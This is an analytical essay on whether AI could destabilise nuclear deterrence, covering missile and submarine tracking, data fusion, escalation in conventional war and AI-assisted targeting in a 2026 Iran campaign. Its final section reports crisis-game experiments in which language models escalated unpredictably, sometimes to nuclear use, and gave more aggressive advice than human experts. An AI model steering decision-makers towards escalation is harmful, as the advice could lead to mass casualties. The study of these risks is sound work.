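Submarines are Lieber and Press's best example. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail into the Atlantic to bring American targets within range, and most of them passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid microphones on the seabed to pick up sound from a layer of deep water, where it travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones gave a rough position, and an American submarine then followed the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided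 at least three times with the submarines they were trailing. At times, according to Lieber and Press, the United States was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. Those waters were too shallow for the deep sound layer, and the Soviet navy could guard them. The Americans responded with sensors they could lay at short notice and long microphone arrays towed by ships. Intelligence centres combined data from these with intercepted signals and satellite images to produce a daily list of each submarine's location. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" that the Navy could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

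The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. A Soviet launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews used radios. Satellites could apparently locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, so analysts also tried to read the messages and map the launchers' movements over years. A stealthy drone meant to watch the launchers continuously never entered service. The pages on this effort in the National Security Agency's history remain blacked out. Long and Green treat the remaining evidence as suggestive, and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

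Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green call the comparison misleading. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, a Scud weighs less than half as much as a mobile intercontinental missile, and conventional bombs require a more exact location than nuclear warheads do. The pilots also took fewer risks than they would have taken to stop a nuclear missile.

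These are good points, but another of their explanations supports the sceptics. The Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, so American receivers could pick up little. A nuclear force could do the same. Long and Green reply that orders would then reach it slowly, or its officers would need authority to fire on their own. A state may therefore be unable to hide its launchers well and still keep tight control of them.

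### Satellites against trucks

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which limits the threat they pose to mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that those conditions hold for about 30% of all hours over land. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four bases were visible at once less than 1% of the time.

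Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. The network could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Building the network and running it for 20 years would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion. Imaging an area 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

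Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds one for $5 million to $10 million that can show details 25 centimetres across. Each satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as those in the 2007 study, so covering the same area costs only slightly less. But a hundred small satellites pass over any one place far more often than one large one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently, so cost alone may no longer protect mobile missiles.

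An attacker that tracks a mobile launcher must still hit it before it moves away. A 1988 American study found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. With a 30-minute flight, the launcher's last known position would be about 42 minutes old when the warheads arrived. At 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be up to 21 kilometres away in either direction along its road. If it could leave the road, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,400 square kilometres.

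The attacker could compensate for that uncertainty with a barrage, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one with other routes. The United States can deliver roughly 1,800 warheads promptly. Attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each, which is twice the number available.

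A disarming strike would need far fewer warheads if the missiles could receive new target positions in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to do this, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert a warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need new missiles as well as better tracking, and rivals would probably notice the missile tests.

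The defender also has cheap ways to hide. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that radar tracking from space is unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable, because states already have countermeasures or could get them cheaply. MacDonald's later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), argued that other studies underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that crews will operate their launchers badly. A well-run force could move in short bursts when few satellites were overhead, hang netting over roads and mix in decoys. In a war it could also attack the satellites.

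In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese physicist Li Bin was less confident that such missiles would survive. He doubted that the space radar then planned could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but thought the American arsenal was so large that the missiles' survival was still not guaranteed. Long and Green object that his study covered only space radar, not drones, ground sensors or intercepted signals. His result suggests that the number of warheads the attacker has may matter as much as how well it can track the missiles.

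In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Suppose a program examined 300,000 lorries and mistook only 1 in 1,000 for a launcher. It would produce 300 false targets, three for every real launcher in a force of 100. This is the same base-rate problem as with false alarms, and the attacker would have to use warheads on each false target.

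All of this applies to launchers that have already left their bases. A launcher parked in a known garage is about as easy to hit as a building. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that saw mobile forces preparing to disperse might be tempted to strike before they left. Satellites would therefore be most useful to an attacker in the first hours of a crisis. An assessor should ask what share of the force is normally out of its garages, because that share may matter more than anything the software does.

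### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio waves, so navies depend mainly on sound to find submarines. Only low-pitched sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping is making the background noisier. Winter-Levy adds that searchers must cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes detecting submarines from space instead. A large constellation of radar satellites would spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and lasers would search for stationary submarines to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any that the satellites found.

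Fetter and Sankaran's figures are strong evidence against the radar part of the scenario. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if it concentrated on one small patch of sea, but the operator must already know where to look. When the radar scans widely, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, so the method works best against a crew that carelessly runs fast and shallow.

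Underwater drones are more plausible, since following a submarine out of port worked in the Cold War. But most drones can't operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where they can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick examined many such measures and countermeasures and concluded that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

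With submarines, the numbers can favour the attacker, because a state may have very few at sea. Britain has one on patrol at any time. An attacker that could follow it with 95% reliability would have nearly a 95% chance of eliminating Britain's deterrent at sea. The same reliability against each of 100 launchers would almost certainly leave some intact. A state with so few submarines at sea depends almost entirely on their being hard to detect. If AI ever made them easy to detect, Britain would have more reason to worry than the United States, which has several at sea.

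### What data fusion adds and what it cannot supply

Data fusion means combining reports from many sensors into a single estimate of where something is. Analysts did this by hand and with early computers during the Cold War. Machine learning could do it much faster and with far more data. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Bracken, who writes about nuclear strategy, says data analytics and computer vision are making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better".

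Fusion helps most when the sensors miss things for unrelated reasons. If three sensors each independently detect a launcher half the time, at least one will detect it 88% of the time. Software can also combine three signals that would each be too weak to report alone. Winter-Levy thinks this could shrink the area that an attacker must search, and therefore bombard, by orders of magnitude.

Software that combines sensor data cannot make up for missing observations. If the launcher is in a tunnel, all three sensors miss it for the same reason, so combining their data adds nothing. Software also cannot predict for certain which way a driver will turn after the missiles have been fired, though years of mapped patrols would improve the guess.

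The most serious gap is in the training data. Developers could train a program on pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing, but China can change the launchers' shape, heat or radio signals on the day a war begins. Fetter and Sankaran note that states may never practise their full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its algorithms would work against them. The software could learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but probably not in the days before a nuclear strike.

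Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that AI will help the side that is hiding. Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), he believes that the limits of reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness unattainable. He describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. A defender could use one to feed an enemy's tracking software a detailed, consistent but false picture.

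Fetter and Sankaran give a practical example, in which a state deploys hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one and uses generative AI to make the decoys' messages hard to tell from genuine traffic. The defender can do this with weaker AI than the attacker's, because it only has to create enough doubt to make a strike look risky.

Geist suggests that some tracking problems may be impossible to compute even for very advanced AI. The evidence does not require a claim this strong, and Winter-Levy is unsure about it. It is enough to make the weaker claim that deception will remain possible and the attacker cannot be sure it has seen through it, since that already makes a disarming strike very risky.

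### Whether a large lead in AI would change this

Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy still paid $1 million for each missile, the leading state could outbuild its rival. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford satellite constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

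His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the companies to eliminate roughly 70 to 80 per cent of their production costs, which include materials, components and technicians' wages as well as office work. AI could lower those costs by making some satellite components cheaper, since research and testing account for much of their price, but the tenfold figure is still optimistic.

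Missile defence matters to the argument because it could stop the missiles that survive a disarming strike. If five missiles survived and the defence had an 80% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 33% chance that none got through. But the interceptors would have to work against a determined enemy. American systems that protect large areas cannot hit targets below about 100 kilometres, and the gliding weapons that Russia and China are developing fly at 40 to 50 kilometres. Interceptors in orbit would have to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn. Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable plan for doing this against missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

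The attacker might also use AI to break into the enemy's command system. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to help, because a cyberattack could delay retaliation while other weapons struck the enemy's nuclear forces. But the attacker can't test the malware on the real network without risking discovery, and retaliation might not depend on that network. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and Russia has Perimeter, a system designed to send launch orders if the country's leaders are killed.

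The speed of change may matter more than the final level of technology. A state can normally build decoys or more launchers when it sees a rival deploying satellites and interceptors. If AI advanced faster than rivals could adapt, their forces might be vulnerable for short periods. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a similar claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a great power's pursuit of superintelligence could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. The Cold War offers some support for this argument, because the Soviet navy took years to respond to American tracking. Even then, Winter-Levy judges, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

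A leader would also have to act on a capability that nobody had ever tried. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI system is 100% certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust that claim enough to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had the bomb. If there were a 1 in 10 chance that 41 launchers would survive, as in the earlier example, most leaders would probably wait.

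An assessor should therefore treat a successful AI-assisted disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States as unlikely in the near term. Such a strike is more plausible against a country with a small arsenal, few launchers and weak air defences. Long and Green think stealthy drones could already follow mobile missiles in North Korea or Pakistan.

### When a state only fears the capability

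Governments have to plan around what an enemy might be able to do, which is unusually hard to judge when it depends on software. A rival can count satellites and interceptors but cannot see whether the program that analyzes the satellite images has improved. If the United States made a breakthrough, China might not notice. China might also imagine a breakthrough that had not happened, and Washington would find it hard to prove that its software did not work.

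But rivals can observe this effort. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in tracking these weapons. Long and Green suggest that leaders might wonder why an enemy had spent so much on counterforce if it thought a first strike irrational. In the threshold model, this doubt makes them think an attack is more likely.

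A fearful state can protect itself in several ways, and most of them create another danger:

- **Dispersing launchers** makes them harder to destroy, but it can look like preparation for an attack. American sensors would record it, and advisers in Washington might argue for striking before the launchers were out of reach. Crews who drive faster to avoid tracking also have more accidents.
- **Delegating authority** to local officers lets them retaliate if the capital is gone or the radios are silent. It also increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. States have been reluctant to do this. Long and Green found no evidence that even Pakistan had delegated authority over its short-range weapons.
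- **Launching on warning** protects silo missiles but leaves the state more exposed to a false alarm.
- **Building more weapons** improves the survivor arithmetic without shortening anyone's decision time. It is expensive, and a rival may respond by building more itself.

China's new silos and its move towards launch on warning fit this list, but fear of American sensors is only one possible explanation. The public evidence does not show that AI in particular played a part. The Soviet case is clearer. Moscow had a spy ring inside the US Navy, and its decision to keep missile submarines in protected waters suggests it took the American threat to them seriously.

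Fear may also affect how states use AI themselves. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states that doubt their ability to retaliate seem more likely than confident ones to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. Horowitz presents this tentatively, because there has been little time to observe this pattern. If it is right, reports that exaggerate American tracking could push weaker states towards riskier automation.

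The same technology can also reduce the fear of a disarming strike. Large groups of small satellites could make warning and communications systems much harder to destroy, so a government would have less reason to think it must fire before it loses contact with its forces. Better observation can also show that a rival is not preparing to attack. AI could help a state test its decoys by trying to find the state's own launchers before a rival does, and a state that trusts its decoys has less need to fire early.

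The last step of the Chinese scenario, in which China fires first, is its weakest. Leaders who fear for their missiles would still gain little by striking first, because China could not destroy the American submarines at sea and would face devastating retaliation. An assessor should therefore be sceptical that Chinese leaders would calmly choose a full first strike. If a conventional war were already destroying their forces, they might use one or two nuclear weapons to shock the United States into stopping it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a related worry that smaller nuclear states may "go early and go massively" to avoid losing their weapons.

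It is more plausible that fear of American tracking leads China to put its silo missiles on launch on warning, and that a sensor error later makes its leaders believe an attack has begun. This could happen even if the tracking software never found a launcher. To test this version, the assessor has to show that fear changed China's launch procedures, and then check whether a second, independent Chinese satellite or radar would expose the error in time.

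## Testing the scenario in which a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

A state's nuclear forces can be attacked without nuclear weapons. The third of the four scenarios begins with a NATO strike on a Russian radar that software proposed as a target for conventional military reasons.

### Posen's argument

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, worked out this route to nuclear war in the 1980s. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could drive leaders to decisions they neither intended nor wanted. His example was a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe. The argument has four steps:

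1. NATO pursues ordinary military aims. It bombs air defences to protect its aircraft, hunts submarines to protect its convoys, and hits radars and command posts to slow the Soviet army.
2. These attacks also weaken Soviet nuclear forces. A gap in the air defences would let nuclear bombers through, some of the submarines carry nuclear missiles, and some command posts control both kinds of force.
3. Soviet leaders see the damage but not the reasons for it, and it looks like the start of a disarming strike.
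4. They put their forces on higher alert, let local officers decide when to launch, or fire a few nuclear weapons to make NATO stop.

The Soviet leaders in this scenario correctly believe that their nuclear forces are getting weaker, and are mistaken only about NATO's purpose, which sensors cannot detect.

The US Navy planned to send attack submarines into the Barents Sea to hunt Soviet missile submarines. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen told Filipoff that this would have turned the conventional phase of a war into the first phase of a nuclear counterforce attack. He wanted to hold the attack submarines back and rely on the barriers NATO already had between the Soviet bases and the Atlantic. He also feared that the Navy would press to send them in during a crisis, because Soviet submarines were easiest to follow as they left port. Supporters of the plan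 thought it would deter Moscow. No such war took place, and Posen knows of no archival study that settles who was right.

### Shared sensors and mixed forces

In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment extends the argument to early-warning and command systems. He calls a non-nuclear strike on a sensor or communications link an "incidental attack" if it is meant to hurt the enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command. He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely and more harmful. Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons can reach more of these systems, and American nuclear forces increasingly share them with conventional forces. The United States also kept fewer backups after the Cold War to save money. Russian and Chinese attacks on American systems carry this danger too.

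A new weapon can give a nuclear early-warning sensor a role in conventional war. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting the launch of a long-range gliding missile. If the United States deployed such missiles with conventional warheads, Russia would use its early-warning satellites to look for them, which would give the United States a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

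The victim of an incidental attack might use nuclear weapons because it feared losing its forces or read the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It might also escalate while it still had the sensors it would need to limit damage in a nuclear war.

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) applied Posen's reasoning to a war between the United States and China. American forces would probably attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. Because China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces, these attacks could threaten its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders under bombardment might overestimate the threat. Talmadge thinks they might then use nuclear weapons in a limited way to gain a military advantage or to coerce Washington into stopping.

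### The case against

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject most of this. They argue that a leader who fears a disarming strike has options besides firing the weapons or losing them. The leader could negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, send submarines to sea or move mobile missiles into tunnels. Firing first at a country that can certainly retaliate would invite the attack the leader fears. They also doubt that a government would have time to launch. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that is detected 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes, probably too soon for a government to identify it, confer and launch.

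They add that dual-use weapons can make a first strike less tempting because an attacker has more targets to destroy. China, for example, has many missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which attacks on dual-use systems, or threats to use such systems, led to nuclear use.

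These objections cast strong doubt on a deliberate, full-scale first strike, for the same reasons that the last step of the Chinese disarming-strike scenario was weak. They cast less doubt on the other outcomes. The six-minute example rules out a snap reaction to one aircraft, but Posen and Talmadge describe leaders watching their forces shrink over days or weeks. Several of the safer options, such as dispersing missiles, look like preparations for an attack. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and delegated authority could plausibly cause an accident.

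They also argue that a state with vulnerable forces could not credibly threaten more after a limited strike, but a state that had lost a third of its launchers would still have the rest. The history is less reassuring than it looks because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 and the United States has never fought an open, large-scale war against a nuclear-armed state. Their 2021 point that China had no robust early-warning system is also dated, since the Pentagon now believes China is moving towards launching on warning.

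In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, objected that Talmadge assumed an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault. He had earlier put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". Talmadge's own estimate is less alarming than her critics imply. She calls the risk "not high in absolute terms" in Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, her essay for general readers. The risk therefore depends heavily on the size and speed of the opening attack, and AI could change both.

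A state in such a war might also use nuclear weapons because it is losing the conventional fight. In the Taiwan war games that The Republic of Agora (2024) describes, three runs ended in nuclear catastrophe, and the organisers saw the main danger as China using nuclear weapons to rescue a failing conventional campaign. An assessor can separate the two explanations by removing the attack on nuclear forces from the scenario and asking whether the leaders would still use nuclear weapons. If they would, the mislabelled radar did not cause the escalation.

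### What AI did in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war in Iran is the best public evidence of how AI affects the pace of a bombing campaign. It began on 28 February with a joint American and Israeli attack. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May (LaPorta, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*), but fighting was still going on in late November.

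Officials have described the role of AI only in general terms. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data (Israel National News, *CENTCOM Chief*). He said some processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command later credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

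Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The published totals count strikes but not the proposals that people rejected, so an outsider cannot tell how closely anyone checked the software's work.

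On the first day, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

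*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle the target list. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to these officials, some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that none of this reporting shows that AI chose the school on its own. People had mislabelled the building years earlier, and the faster process gave them less chance to notice the mistake.

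### What Iran can show about a nuclear-armed enemy

A dual-use site could end up on a target list in the same way. One database might list a buried cable as an army communications line, while a note that it also carries nuclear orders is stored in another system. The Iran case is therefore useful evidence for the first half of the scenario, up to the approval of the strike.

It provides almost no evidence about the second half. Within days, Cooper reported attacks on Iranian air defences, mobile launchers, missile command posts and a submarine, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*. These are close to the targets that worried Posen. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders had no deterrent to lose and American planners had no reason to spare a site for fear of nuclear retaliation. Against Russia or China, the planners might well work more slowly, although the pressure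 to win quickly would also be greater.

O'Connor reports that in July Cooper told Washington the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. If software emptied the list of ordinary targets during a long war with China, commanders who wanted to keep up the pace would have to consider the sites they had been avoiding.

Better software might not help, according to Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the State Department. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he argues that leaders fighting a nuclear-armed enemy have to win the conventional war and control nuclear escalation at the same time, and that some targets matter to both aims. Developers can train software to find the strikes that best serve the first aim, but it is much less clear how they could train it to judge what an enemy leader will fear. Ford therefore expects more nuclear danger from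 AI in conventional warfare than from AI inside nuclear command.

### More targets and less time for each

Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Neither is long enough to work out how an enemy's nuclear commanders would interpret a strike, so that question has to be settled before the target reaches the operator.

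Invented figures can illustrate the effect of speed. Suppose 2% of proposed targets have some link to nuclear forces and the database omits that link for a tenth of them. A campaign that considers 1,000 targets a day would then consider two unlabelled nuclear-linked sites each day.

| Campaign | Unlabelled sites proposed per day | Share caught before the strike | Struck by mistake per day |
|---|---|---|---|
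| 100 targets a day, careful review | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 targets a day, careful review | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 targets a day, hurried review | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 targets a day, hurried review and a software check | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |

The slow campaign makes one such mistake every ten days and the hurried one makes 16. The software check in the last row catches three-quarters of what the hurried reviewers miss, but a hurried campaign with this check still makes four times as many mistakes as the slow one. A real country would soon run out of such sites, but the first few days of a war may matter most.

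Software like that in the last row is feasible. After Minab, according to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers might have missed. A similar tool could compare each proposed target with a list of nuclear-linked sites, search unconnected databases for warnings, and block the strike until a senior officer had reviewed it. It could do this for every target at any hour, which tired staff could not. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. The same may be true of features that prevent nuclear escalation.

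However, a site's links to nuclear forces are harder to identify than a school, because states keep their nuclear communications secret, whereas the Minab school had its own website. A state could also protect ordinary command posts by falsely claiming that they served its nuclear forces. And a planner would also need a complete list of an enemy's nuclear-linked sites to prepare a disarming strike, so the enemy would be alarmed to learn that such a list existed.

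A commander can still choose to hit a flagged site. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* suggests that limited or reversible attacks on command systems would tempt both sides early in a crisis, because they bring a military advantage and outsiders may never see them.

### Disabling missiles before launch

American officials call stopping a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because the time before launch is on the left of a timeline. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo from the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper missile defence than interceptors alone. A Trump administration review of missile defence later added attacks on launchers to the overall plan. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that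 this amounted to a first-strike capability, whatever the United States called it.

Both descriptions can be accurate. If an enemy is about to fire conventional missiles at an American base, disabling them first is self-defence. But if the same crews and networks also handle nuclear missiles, the attack also removes part of the enemy's deterrent. A government that finds foreign code in its launch network cannot easily tell which missiles the code was meant to stop, or whether there is more of it elsewhere. AI could make such operations more attractive by finding software weaknesses and predicting launches. The New Republic credits this kind of sabotage with degrading North Korean missile tests under President Obama, but new missiles often fail without being sabotaged, so failed tests are weak evidence that it works.

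For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution worked with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer to study this kind of capability in a crisis game. The 580 human players worked in groups as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command, and whether its own nuclear command had a weakness. Groups that knew of a weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some delegated or automated the launch decision. Groups that had the cyber weapon were more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear forces aggressively.

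These results support Kroenig and Massa on how the victim behaves, since fear alone did not make players fire. They also suggest that an attacker who trusts its technology too much may be the greater danger. The players were not real leaders, and the game involved cyber weapons rather than AI, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork. A later game Schneider helped design gave 214 national security specialists a fictional crisis between the United States and China involving AI-enabled weapons. Its published results mainly compare the human teams with language models, so they are more useful for testing the bad-advice scenario.

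### A strike on one radar

If Russia invaded the Baltic states, NATO would need time to reinforce the few troops it has there. Acton expects that this would probably lead the United States to strike deep inside Russia, including at command and sensor sites.

NATO's software ranks targets by how much destroying them would help the reinforcements. It puts a large radar near the top because the radar tracks American satellites that guide NATO's weapons. The database lists the site as "space surveillance". The radar also provides warning of ballistic missiles, but that role is recorded in a system the software cannot search.

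An assessor should question this step, because it is the least realistic. Russia has few large early-warning radars, and specialists know where they are, so a NATO planner would probably recognise one even if it were mislabelled in the database. The mistake is more believable for a satellite ground station or a communications cable. If the target has to be a radar, a more plausible version is that the commander knows about its nuclear role and decides that the war requires the strike anyway. AI then contributes by ranking the radar highly and shortening the discussion.

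A reviewer then spends 45 seconds checking the location, the risk to civilians and the legal justification, and finds no problems. Nobody on the shift is assigned to consider how Moscow would see the strike. Acton suggests making one senior official responsible for this kind of risk, and Posen wants civilian leaders to read the operational plans themselves. Either measure would work best before the war, when there is still time to take the radar off the list. With neither in place, the commander approves the strike and missiles destroy the radar.

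Russian leaders now have to guess why NATO struck the radar. Suppose they had previously put the chance that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike at 1%. They think there is a 90% chance that it would destroy this radar before a nuclear strike, and a 30% chance that it would do so in a purely conventional war. The formula used earlier for alarms then raises their estimate to about 3%. But if NATO has been careful to avoid such sites, they might put the chance of its destroying the radar in a conventional war at only 3%, and their estimate would rise to about 23%. The same mistake is therefore more alarming if NATO rarely makes it, which is a good reason for NATO to have a way of telling Moscow quickly that the strike was an error.

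Even 23% would fall short of the first-strike threshold for a state that still had its submarines and mobile missiles. Losing the radar could matter more a day later, if a satellite gave a false warning of a launch from the direction the radar used to cover. Russian officers would then have no second kind of sensor to check the warning against.

In the one real case available for comparison, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up, so Moscow could be sure that the attack was not the start of a disarming strike, but it could not be sure of that if the attack came from American missiles.

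## Testing the bad-advice scenario: what language models do in nuclear crisis experiments

In the fourth scenario, a language model compares options for an American adviser and overstates the chance that the enemy will back down. The adviser recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the president orders it. No language model is publicly known to have given such advice in a real crisis. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe an invented crisis to a model and record which option it picks. Across these experiments, models choose to use nuclear weapons anywhere from almost never to nearly every time.

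### The first experiments

Much of the later work builds on Rivera and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused its design and describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each game, eight copies of one model played nations with their own histories and aims for 14 simulated days. Every day the nations chose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model wrote up the results for the next day. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with nothing unusual. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

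Every model escalated early, and none brought tensions down over the 14 days. Escalation came in unpredictable jumps, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model that had not been trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. Commercial chatbots normally have this training, so the GPT-4-Base result is weak evidence about them.

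Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave language models the same fictional US–China crisis as the national security specialists in Schneider's later game. This is the only experiment in this section that compares models with human experts, but it offered no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls the models "significantly more aggressive". The summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues is closer to the original paper, which used "significantly" for the effect of changing the scenario.

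Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Payne and, separately, Jensen's team ran experiments on newer models, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Models playing national leaders

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the early Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

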